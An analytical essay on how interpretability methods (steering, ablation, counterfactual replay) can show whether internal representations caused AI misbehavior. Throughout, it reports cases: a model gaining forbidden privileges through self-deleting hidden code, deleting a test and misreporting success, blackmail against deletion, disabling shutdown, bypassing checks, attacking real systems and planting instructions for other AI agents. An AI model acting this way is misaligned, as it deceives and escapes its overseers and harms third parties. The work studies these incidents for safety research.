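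A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" had a more complicated effect. In one session, the model had searched another program's memory for login credentials it did not have. Strongly adding the feature made such searches less common because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Subtracting it also made them less common, because the model used ordinary means and never considered searching. In some other settings, moderate addition increased misbehavior and stronger addition reduced it. Anthropic explains these results by proposing that the feature carries both the idea of a risky action and a negative judgment of it.

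Comparing only addition with subtraction could hide such effects. Suppose the model searched for credentials in 60% of unsteered runs, 20% of runs where researchers added the feature, and 20% of runs where they subtracted it. The difference between addition and subtraction would be zero, although each reduced the rate by 40 percentage points.

### From control to natural use

People who infer from a steering result that a concept drives a behavior rely on an argument like this:

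1. Adding $v$ makes the behavior more common.
2. The concept in $v$'s label is what produces this change.
3. The added vector acts through a pathway that the model itself uses.
4. In ordinary runs, the activation along $v$ gets large enough to affect the behavior.
5. Therefore $v$ represents the concept, and the concept drives the behavior.

A steering experiment directly tests only the first premise. The second fails if $v$ contains several concepts. Xenos and colleagues built vectors for ten AxBench concepts from examples that mostly came from one topic. The vectors pointed largely toward that topic (cosine similarity 0.85) and scored 0.31 on average, compared with 0.57 for vectors built from balanced examples. Removing the topic's direction raised the score to 0.58. The unwanted topic was easy to notice because it made steering worse. But if a "deception" vector also contained "failed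 tests", and the "failed tests" part produced the false reports, steering would appear to work very well.

Behavior alone also doesn't show which part of a steering vector matters. Suppose a model's output depends only on the first of two numbers. Steering with $(1, 0)$ and with $(1, 5)$ then has the same effect, although the cosine similarity of the two vectors is only 0.2. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument in general form and tests it on five traits in two models. One pair of vectors produced similar results despite a cosine similarity of −0.54. The experiments are less convincing than the theory, since two vectors will also produce similar results if neither has much effect.

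Tests of specificity can support the second premise. Researchers can check whether the vector changes the behavior it is named for more than it changes related behaviors, and whether it does so on prompts unlike those used to build it. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) applies the first check to models that process images and text. In one test, random vectors raised the score for the target emotion by 0.21 and the scores for other emotions by 0.22, whereas the emotion vectors affected their target emotions more than others. For the "deception" vector, researchers could measure whether it also makes the model careless with test logs or pessimistic about its work.

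The third premise is false if steering activates a dormant pathway, which some swaps also do. Suppose a model refuses whenever $u + 3s$ is greater than 2. In ordinary runs, $u$ is 4 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and $s$ is always 0.

| Change to $s$ | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 (refuses) | 0 (complies) |
| Add 1 | 7 (refuses) | 3 (refuses) |
| Subtract 1 | 1 (complies) | −3 (complies) |
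| Set to its average | 4 (refuses) | 0 (complies) |

Adding to $s$ makes the model refuse and subtracting from it prevents refusals, even though the model never uses $s$. Only mean ablation, in the last row, shows that $s$ is unused.

Subtraction is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports good evidence of control over analogies in Gemma-2-9B. Adding a vector raised the analogy score from 2.74 to 3.53, while random vectors of the same length left overall performance unchanged. Subtracting the vector from prompts that naturally call for analogies lowered the score from 3.22 to 2.41. But a model in which the vector worked like $s$ could give the same results. Mean or resample ablation would be a better test of whether the model uses the direction, if researchers also checked for backup components.

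The fourth premise depends on the dose. Suppose false reports become more common only when the projection onto the "deception" direction exceeds 18, but the projection never exceeds 13 in unsteered runs. Steering along the direction can then produce false reports, but the direction probably doesn't cause them in unsteered runs. Researchers should therefore measure the range of the projection in unsteered runs and report the effect of doses that keep it within that range.

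Patching the whole activation at that layer is a more informative check than swapping only its projection onto $v$, which is much the same as steering by a natural amount. Suppose that adding 2 units of "deception", a natural amount, makes 5% of truthful reports false, and adding 10 units makes 70% false. If swapping in whole activations from false reports makes 40% false, the layer carries information that matters, but "deception" at natural levels probably accounts for only a small part of the effect. If the whole swap has no effect, the 70% probably comes from a pathway that the model doesn't use when it writes a false report on its own.

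## Whether a representation drove one particular action

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about general causation, while "smoking caused this patient's lung cancer" is about particular causation, which philosophers also call actual causation. A doctor can know the first without knowing whether the second is true. Effect claims about a neural network are general, whereas a contribution claim, such as "the 'deception' feature helped produce this false report", is particular.

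General data can still give odds for a particular case. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of every 1,000 smokers get lung cancer, against 20 of every 1,000 otherwise similar people who never smoked. With $p_1 = 0.20$ for the rate among smokers and $p_0 = 0.02$ for the rate among the others, the share of smokers' cancers that would not have occurred without smoking is at least

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.18}{0.20} = 90\%.$$

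Up to 20 of the 200 patients would have got cancer anyway, but the doctor can't tell which ones from these figures, and she can't rerun a patient's life without cigarettes. Researchers can often rerun a language model from just before it acted, but they still have to decide what to keep the same between runs, and what counts as causing an action when several things could have produced it.

### When the but-for test fails

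Under the but-for test, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the idea to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis, and argues that interpretability research takes it for granted. Researchers apply this test when they ablate a feature and check whether the model still acts the same way.

An example from the philosopher Ned Hall shows how the test fails. In the overdetermination version, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have shattered it alone. The bottle would still have shattered without Suzy's throw, or without Billy's, so by the but-for test neither throw was a cause. In the pre-emption version, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through empty air. Suzy clearly broke the bottle, but it would have broken without her because Billy's rock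 would then have hit it.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles both cases. In a later version by Halpern, an event caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. Both the event and the outcome occurred.
2. There is some set of other facts (possibly none) such that, if we hold them as they actually were and change the event, the outcome changes.
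3. No part of the event would be enough by itself to meet the second condition.

In the pre-emption case, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Removing Billy's throw changes nothing, whichever actual facts we hold fixed, so his throw was not a cause. When both rocks hit at once, the bottle survives only if we remove both throws. The two throws together are then the cause, and each is part of it. The original definition also allows us to set some facts to values they did not have, such as Billy not throwing, so in this case it counts each throw as a cause by itself.

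*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes the key device as a partial intervention, which leaves a chosen set of variables undisturbed. The paper also finds an anomaly in how the definition distinguishes overdetermination from pre-emption, so the definition is open to dispute. Its results also depend on which variables we include. In the pre-emption case, we need a variable for whether Billy's rock hit the bottle as well as one for whether he threw it.

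Researchers cannot identify those variables from behavior alone. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) gives an example with three artificial neurons, named for a general, a major and a private. The general's firing causes the private's, but the private would have fired without it because the major acts as a backup. Two systems can therefore produce the same outputs from the same inputs through different causes. Researchers who can see inside a network are better able to identify those causes than someone who has only its answers.

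In the invented network with a backup component, experimenters can use this access to test whether component A caused the model to write "passed". Ablating A alone activates its backup, B, so the model still writes "passed". But B contributed nothing in the original run, so the experimenters can hold it at zero while removing A. The model then writes "failed", which means that A caused "passed" by Halpern and Pearl's definition.

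The ordinary ablation shows that the model would have written "passed" without A, which matters to a developer who hopes to prevent false reports by suppressing A. The rerun with B held at zero helps explain the incident because it shows that A produced the word on this occasion. The feature can therefore have caused the act even though it "was not necessary" for it.

### Redundant causes and broken chains in networks

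Mueller treats backup heads and the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for a removed layer, as cases of pre-emption. He says that ablating components one at a time would reveal the component that produced the behavior but not its backup, which researchers would find only after removing the first component. This is true when the backup compensates only partly, as it did in most of the Hydra experiments. If the backup replaces the whole contribution, as B does, ablating either component alone reveals nothing.

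Overdetermination is harder to search for because there is no obvious place to start. Mueller imagines two neurons that each push a third neuron almost to its maximum. With both active, removing one barely lowers the third neuron's activation, so an experimenter would probably dismiss both. He notes that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model when he wrote. Components' effects usually add together, so each component measurably changes the output scores. This is a good reason to record how much suppressing a component changes the probability of an act, as well as whether the act still happens. Mueller recommends ablating a component where it is active and also injecting high activations where it is inactive.

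An event can also cause a second event that causes a third, without itself causing the third. For example, a boulder rolling toward a hiker makes her duck, and she survives because she ducked, but she does not survive because of the boulder. Similarly, a failed test could lead a coding model to repair a program, and the repair could lead it to report that the test passed. But the model would also have reported a pass if the test had never failed.

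So if researchers show that a "concealment" feature changed a model's plan, and that the plan changed its next command, they have not yet shown that the feature changed the command. Mueller cites a condition from Halpern under which the first event in such a chain does cause the last. Every path from the first event to the last must run through the middle one, and the first must be able to give the middle one any of its possible values. He thinks single neurons, attention heads and SAE features will rarely meet this condition, since information can usually go around them. In principle, researchers can test for the effect directly by changing the feature and checking whether the command changes.

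The opposite mistake is to dismiss everything that doesn't visibly change the output. An earlier study of a small model, Pythia 70M, had found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but no sign of what produced it. Mueller repeated the search, this time trying to explain that feature rather than the model's answer. He found that detectors for particular numbers led to detectors for sequences of numbers, which led to detectors for increasing sequences. These detectors are part of the explanation of how the feature arose, even if removing one of them would barely affect the final answer.

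### Rerunning one episode

The randomness in a language model's output comes from sampling, the step in which it picks each token. One method of sampling, the Gumbel-max trick, draws a random number $u_v$ from a particular distribution for each token $v$, adds it to the token's score $\ell_v$, and picks the largest sum:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v\,(\ell_v + u_v).$$

Sampling can be done by adding random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the model's token scores and picking the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability that the model assigned to it. The scores and the random numbers together determine the token, so researchers can suppress a feature, let the model compute new scores, add the same random numbers and see whether the token changes.

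*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this record-and-replay method to produce alternative versions of student writing. It changes the target grade in the prompt and reuses the same random numbers, which keeps the new text close to the original. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, apply the method to changes in the model itself. They also show that if the random numbers weren't saved, new ones can be drawn from those that would have produced the observed text. Rerunning the model this way gives a range of possible outcomes rather than a single outcome.

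The method has a property called counterfactual stability, which *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) explains. If the original run picked "hide" over "disclose", and the change makes "hide" more probable relative to "disclose", the rerun cannot switch to "disclose". With fresh random numbers, it could switch by chance, and an experimenter might mistake that for an effect of the feature.

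The answer also depends on how the system samples. Imagine that a model chooses "hide" with probability 0.6 and "disclose" with 0.4, and that suppressing a feature reverses these figures. Both of the following samplers draw a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and respect the probabilities exactly:

| Sampler | Original run | With the feature suppressed | Share of "hide" runs that switch |
|---|---|---|---|
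| Fixed order | "hide" if $U < 0.6$ | "hide" if $U < 0.4$ | One third |
| Most probable token first | "hide" if $U < 0.6$ | "disclose" if $U < 0.6$ | All |

The choice between these samplers affects whether a given "hide" depended on the feature, but no amount of data on how often each word appears could distinguish them. Ravfogel and colleagues make this point generally and conclude that researchers must specify the sampler before they can discuss counterfactuals. They defend the Gumbel version partly by citing its earlier use in research on human choices. For an incident in a real system, the relevant sampler is the one the system used, which its developer can look up.

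Without the original noise, researchers can still put limits on the answer by rerunning the episode many times with fresh noise. Let $p_1$ be the share of reruns that contain the act with the feature intact, and $p_0$ the share with it suppressed. The probability that the original act depended on the feature then lies between

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{1 - p_0}{p_1}\right).$$

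The formula from the smoking example gives the lower limit. For the two samplers, the limits are one third and 1, the same values as in the table. If the act appears in 80% of intact reruns and 4% of suppressed ones, the lower limit is 95%, so the choice of sampler hardly matters. These limits apply to reruns of one episode from one starting point. Rates from a collection of different episodes would be much weaker evidence about this one.

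Long episodes are harder to replay. Once the rerun differs from the original by one token, the saved noise for later positions is applied to different text and is less closely tied to the original choices. Researchers should decide in advance what counts as the same action, since a model that no longer deletes its code might hide the edit another way.

### Where the dispute over counterfactuals lies

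Joshi and colleagues argue that claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Mueller thinks counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers have complete control over the computation. Both can be right, because researchers can easily compute what a model would have written with different activations, but it is much harder to establish what it would have written if it had not represented concealment.

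One reason is that an edit may change more than the concept in its label. Joshi and colleagues warn that an intervention also affects how the rest of the network processes the changed value, so a result may reflect where the replacement value came from or how strongly the researchers applied it. Ravfogel and colleagues found such side effects when they compared original texts with their counterfactual versions from GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B. For example, an intervention that targeted gender also altered completions unrelated to gender. The researchers used the same random noise for both versions, so they could see these changes without differences from a new random draw.

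The other reason is that researchers have to choose what stays constant. The text so far, the random numbers and the state of the computer are natural candidates, but the choice is less clear for the model's other features. If suppressing "concealment" also weakens a feature for "restricted file", researchers could accept that as a normal consequence or restore the second feature to its original level. Similarly, they could let a backup component respond or hold it at its original value. Joshi and colleagues would want a structural model to justify each choice. In practice, researchers can run several versions. If a false report becomes truthful whether they set "concealment" to zero, to its average or to its value in a similar honest run, and whether or not they hold related features fixed, the conclusion doesn't depend much on any one choice. If the results differ, Joshi and colleagues'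 caution is justified, and the researchers should report which edit produced which outcome.

### The hidden edit in Claude Mythos Preview

The Mythos Preview episode took place in an internal session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An early version of the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. Anthropic reports that after a long search for workarounds, the model found a way to inject code into a configuration file that would run with privileges it was not supposed to have. The model described the approach as "sneaky".

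Features that Anthropic associates with backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware were active as the model composed the plan. The researchers also used an activation verbalizer, the same kind of tool as a natural language autoencoder. Its descriptions became more excited in tone, with phrases such as "This is the EXPLOIT CHAIN!". Other descriptions mentioned a malicious style of code and contained a prediction that the model was about to set a malicious configuration value.

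The model then designed the code to disable itself after running, and explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Anthropic calls this "technically a plausible justification", and programmers do remove temporary changes for that reason. But features related to strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the cleanup commands, and the verbalizer described them as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Other descriptions mentioned keeping the original lines, adding harmless-looking entries, and copying a section of the original file so that the change would not stand out. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active while the model wrote the line that switched the exploit on.

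Several readings are consistent with each other, which is better evidence than a single active feature. But by the time the model wrote its cleanup commands, the session already contained an unauthorized workaround, the word "sneaky" and code that would erase itself. A careful human reader would think of concealment at that point without having helped plan it.

Anthropic reports no causal test for this episode. Its steering experiment on the "unsafe and risky code" feature used another session, in which the model searched for login credentials, and strengthening the feature there led to refusals. The feature active in this episode, despite its label "concealment", might therefore have been restraining the model, in which case suppressing it would have made the self-deleting code more likely.

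The timing of the readings doesn't settle the matter, because a feature that is active while the model writes the cleanup can influence the rest of the cleanup but not an earlier decision to include one. Timing was more informative in a second episode, in which the model was told not to read database records that held the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search query that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the query, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the query was an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer was visible. The model then submitted the leaked value and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion, reasoning in writing that the interval should be "tight but not implausibly tight". This written reasoning is better evidence of what shaped the answer than the features are, though researchers could still test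 whether removing that reasoning would have changed the interval.

To test the hidden edit, researchers could cut the transcript just before the model first planned to make the code disable itself. Anthropic used the same technique to study destructive actions. The researchers would then lower the concealment feature to its level in similar sessions where the model changed a configuration file openly, and rerun the session with the saved noise, if they had it, and many times with fresh noise. As a control, they would make equally large changes along unrelated directions. If lowering the feature left the model still writing working code for the permissions but no longer making it disable itself, that would be evidence that the feature drove the hidden edit.

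### A worked likelihood ratio

With invented numbers, the evidence from this episode can be strong at one level and weak at another. Say the concealment feature is active with probability 0.90 when the model represents concealment and 0.001 when it does not. For the claim that the model represented concealment, an active feature gives

$$LR = \frac{0.90}{0.001} = 900.$$

Now take the claim that this representation drove the self-deletion. The serious alternative is that the model merely registered that what it was doing looked like concealment. Say the feature is active with probability 0.90 if it drove the act and 0.60 if the model only registered the resemblance. The same active feature then gives

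$$LR = \frac{0.90}{0.60} = 1.5.$$

If the two accounts were equally likely beforehand, the reading raises the probability that the representation drove the action from 50% to 60%. Carrying over the likelihood ratio of 900 would instead give 99.9%.

Next, the researchers suppress the feature and replay the episode, and the model no longer makes its code disable itself. If the representation drove the act, this might happen with probability 0.70, since a backup could sometimes produce the same code. If the model only registered the resemblance, it might happen with probability 0.10, because the edit could disrupt the act in some other way. The suppression result has a ratio of 7:

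| Finding | Probability if it drove the act | Probability if it was only registered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is active | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| The act disappears under suppression | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.06 | 10.5 |

From even odds, the two findings together give a probability of about 91%. If the model had made its code disable itself despite the suppression, the second ratio would have been $0.30/0.90$, or one third, and the probability would have dropped to 33%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that, under either account, the feature's activity doesn't affect how likely the suppression is to work. If it does, the second pair of probabilities has to be conditional on the first finding.

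A crude edit makes the evidence considerably weaker. If random changes of the same size stopped the self-deletion half the time, the two probabilities for the suppression result might be 0.85 and 0.50, a ratio of only 1.7.

The ratio of 900 is fragile as well, because it assumes that the researchers chose the feature before they looked at the transcript. Suppose they instead searched 1,000 features whose labels would all have seemed relevant, each with a false-alarm probability of 0.001. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

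$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

Finding one active feature would then have a ratio of at most about 1.6, even for the claim that the model represented concealment. Anthropic's monitoring pipeline partly guards against this by starting from a prespecified list of concepts and flagging a transcript only if a feature exceeds the 99th percentile of a calibration set. However, the researchers added features to the list after examining individual transcripts.

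In a real case, researchers would have to estimate these numbers from episodes with known causes. They could train models to hide edits for a known reason, build sessions that only look like concealment, and measure how often the feature is active in each. Until someone does this, a ratio such as 1.5 only illustrates the reasoning.

### Suppressing awareness of being tested

The best-developed test of whether a detected belief affects behavior concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers experiments that inhibit representations of this awareness in honeypots, which tempt the model to misbehave, and in audits over several turns of conversation. Anthropic has since repeated the approach with later models. For Claude Opus 4.6, inhibition modestly increased some forms of misbehavior, according to a passage of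 the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

Anthropic first looked for signs that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested during automated audits, in which another AI model plays a user or sets up a scenario to draw out misbehavior. It removed the audits whose scenarios openly mentioned testing, applied the verbalizer just before each of Mythos Preview's replies, and had a model judge the resulting descriptions. The judge found awareness in 7.6% of the replies, mostly without any sign of it in the text, and no awareness in 83.0%, while 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 replies from real programming sessions inside the company, the rate of awareness was roughly 0.3%.

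The gap between 7.6% and 0.3% shows that the detector separates audits from ordinary programming. The gap doesn't measure the false-alarm rate in tense situations outside tests, which Anthropic says could be higher. A second detector, a direction computed from prompts that announced a test and prompts that didn't, agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

The researchers subtracted one of three vectors at every layer of an earlier version of the model to suppress its awareness of being tested. They had built the vectors from prompts about recognizing a test, monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Stronger suppression would have started to make the output unusual. With a vector subtracted, the model mentioned being tested less often, and its average misbehavior in the audits increased moderately. Control vectors, such as one built from sentences about trains, had smaller effects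 or no significant effects.

Most of the increase came from the model cooperating with users who wanted help with something harmful. Unprompted deception and obedience to harmful system prompts rose less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Anthropic found only limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

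Later results are mixed. Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a draft of the alignment section of the Opus 4.7 system card. One of the main concerns in that review, quoted in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, was that suppressing awareness of being tested increased deceptive behavior more than in recent earlier models. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* notes that Opus 4.8 expressed awareness of tests in writing more than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview did, although one auditing tool suggested the opposite. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models do and that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behavior but considers the trend worth watching.

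These experiments support the claim that subtracting the vectors makes some kinds of misbehavior more common in audits. It is less certain that a belief about being tested is responsible. The vectors may also represent suspicion, since prompts about tests and monitoring often involve someone with hidden aims. A less suspicious model would be more willing to help a user with bad intentions, whether or not it thought it was in a test, and Anthropic saw the largest effect on cooperation with misuse. A vector for distrust of the user would be a better control than sentences about trains, which cannot rule this out. Researchers could also check whether suppression changes behavior mainly in the audits where they had detected awareness of being tested. If it has the same effect in the other audits, the effect probably comes from something other than a belief about being tested.

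The results also don't show why the model behaved well in a particular audit. In one audit, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace and refused to buy weapons-grade uranium for a user. Its written reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer described a safety evaluation. Either consideration might have been enough to make it refuse. If the model still refused when evaluation awareness was suppressed, that awareness could still have contributed to the original refusal, as Suzy's rock did when Billy's hit at the same moment. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the representations of harm and evaluation awareness, separately and together, and measure how much each change lowered the probability of refusing.

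Anthropic reports a related finding, awareness of being graded during training, but states that it did not test whether this awareness affected what the model did. In one episode, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of the tokens and included a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. If that description is right, the worry was a reason not to delete the file.

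## What a claim of intent needs beyond a cause

Even if researchers proved that a representation of concealment made Mythos Preview hide its edit, they would not know whether the model understood that Anthropic didn't want the edit hidden. To claim that a language model acted with intent, researchers would also need to show that the act went against what its users or developers wanted, and that the model knew this.

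The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls research into why a model took a worrying action "model forensics". It defines a bad action as misalignment if the model knew the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and as a mistake if the model caused harm without realizing it. The right remedy depends on which it was. If a coding agent deletes the code that monitors it to make a program faster, a filter that asks for approval before destructive commands may be enough. An agent that deleted the code to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to monitor their internal coding agents, which will turn up more suspicious actions to explain.

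### How a "deception" feature can contribute to a mistake

In the invented case of the false test report, suppose the project's files include notes for a product demonstration that call for a sample report with every test passing. The model mistakes these notes for part of its instructions. It represents the report as false, and the "deception" feature helps it write a convincing one, so suppressing the feature makes the report truthful. The identity and contribution claims are both true. But the model thinks the company wants a sample report, so the false report is a mistake.

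Suppressing the feature can't show whether the model misunderstood. If suppression makes the report truthful 70% of the time whether or not the model misunderstood, the likelihood ratio for intent is $0.70/0.70 = 1$. The researchers should instead change what the model has reason to believe about the company's wishes, for example by adding a line saying that engineers will use the report to decide whether to release the program. If a model that had misunderstood would still report falsely 10% of the time, and one that had understood would do so 80% of the time, another false report gives a ratio of $0.80/0.10 = 8$ in favor of intent.

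DeepSeek R1 made a similar error in a math test whose documentation described what would happen if the model scored too well. It often took the documentation as an instruction to underperform.

A model that suspects an action is harmful and goes ahead without finding out falls between the two definitions. Criminal law often calls this recklessness and places it between intent and accident. Several of the incidents that developers investigated in 2026 were of this kind.

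### Three alarming cases with benign explanations

The same post lists ten cases in which researchers investigated alarming behavior and found a benign explanation. In one, models solving math problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced this apparent self-preservation to confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated that the shutdown instruction took priority, the behavior disappeared. A clearer instruction would have given a model that was trying to survive little reason to allow the shutdown.

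In another case, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, to write a prompt that would make an older model better at math in general. It often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. When the researchers required it to write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They concluded that the model had shown poor judgment rather than cheated deliberately. That is plausible, but the requirement could also have deterred a model that knew it was cheating, since it would have had to admit this or lie about it in writing.

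The evidence in the third case explains the behavior without fully excusing it. In 86% of runs, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The rate fell to 18% when Hopman and others removed one instruction telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Macar and others found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. The instruction evidently caused most of the blackmail, but a model whose prompt led it to blackmail someone may still know that nobody wants it to.

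### The Kimi K2 Thinking investigation

*Model Incrimination* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, sets out a two-step protocol for such investigations and applies it in six environments where models act in worrying ways. Researchers first read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses about why it acted. Because that reasoning is not always faithful, they then test the hypotheses by changing the environment, and use other methods where needed. Nobody knows the true reason for the model's action, so the standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

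In one investigation, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check for type errors (places where a program may handle the wrong kind of data) to a software library, add a small marker file, and commit the file to the project's history. The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The model could fix the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, or arguments that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

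The researchers tested three hypotheses by their predictions:

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids effort. | With fewer errors to fix, it goes around the check less often. | The rate fell smoothly. |
| It mistakenly thinks it should leave the errors alone. | When asked about the situation in the third person, it sometimes advises against fixing them. | It never did. |
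| It knows that the developer would disapprove. | After a workaround, it more often chooses a narrow review that would miss what it did. | It did not. |

The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. The first two results are good evidence that the workaround was deliberate. The third is much weaker, as they acknowledge. The model might have recognized the test, found the choice of review confusing, or been unwilling to cover up something it knew was wrong.

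How strongly the lack of a cover-up counts against misalignment depends on how often a model that knew better would attempt one. Suppose the researchers had looked at 30 workarounds, and a model with nothing to hide always chose the broad review. If a model that knew better chose the narrow review 10% of the time, the probability of seeing no narrow reviews would be $0.9^{30} \approx 4\%$, and the result would be strong evidence against misalignment. If it did so only 2% of the time, the probability would be $0.98^{30} \approx 55\%$, and the result would be weak evidence. Nobody has measured this rate. People often break rules openly, and the definition of misalignment doesn't require hiding anything. The finding that the model always advises fixing the errors even counts slightly toward misalignment, because such a model seems to know what the user wants.

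### Anthropic's assessment of four break-ins

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden data. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

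Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a stranger's system after its own target shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into someone else's machine after its task had become impossible and its attempts to abort had failed. Anthropic studied the first three incidents in depth.

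Anthropic's account of the models' beliefs changed within six weeks. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents and stated that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning as one of the problems. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

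To learn more about those beliefs, the researchers cut the transcripts at many points, asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems, and sampled its answers. Soon after it decided to upload the package, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, although it had seen much more evidence that the network was real. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the session on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the session, Mythos 5 had interpreted its evidence this way in only 1% of its actions. When the question was presented as a private note that no operator would read, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise.

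Opus 4.7 gave a different account, describing its target as a real company in 89% of answers but itself as authorized to be there in 75%.

The researchers then edited the transcripts and reran the models from points near the harmful actions:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the network is real | It said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, as before. |
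| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host is live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of reruns. |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the environment is real | It backed off in every rerun, compared with 14% after a neutral statement. |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is years old | It engaged with the company's site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. |
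| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access is not permitted | It engaged in 23%, mostly by only reading data. |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | It never engaged. |

These results help show which belief each model's conduct depended on. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence changed nothing, but it mostly stopped once it learned that it had no permission. Its attack looks like a careless mistake about authorization. The Mythos 5 attack is harder to excuse, because signs of a real network changed what the model said much more than what it did. Still, it dropped its original plan when told explicitly that its targets were real, so it was not indifferent to whether they were.

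The internal evidence came from natural language autoencoders and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Mythos 5 explicitly described the environment as simulated in 234 actions, but in 44 of them (19%) the autoencoder's explanations indicated that the environment was real. The template lens showed slightly more activity for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" in sentences that called the environment simulated (11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a matched control). Because the autoencoder's explanations often contain false claims, the 19% would be more informative if compared with the rate for sessions in which the network really was simulated.

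The explanations also described 4% of Mythos 5's reassuring answers as rationalizations, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this could be harmless, because the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and the explanations may simply describe that text.

The researchers changed the text that the models saw, not their activations, so they didn't test whether a hidden representation of the network as real affected what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic accordingly calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own, and only "weakly" suggestive that the model's statements failed to reflect its internal beliefs. It is firmer about the conduct, which it describes as biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. It considers the model's confidence in the simulation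 unjustified and "perhaps not genuine", but doesn't say that the model knew the network was real.

### The UK AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026, after deliberately giving models internet access. AISI found that models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations across 10 of 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, and planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when AISI disclosed the incident in August, its researchers were not yet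 sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

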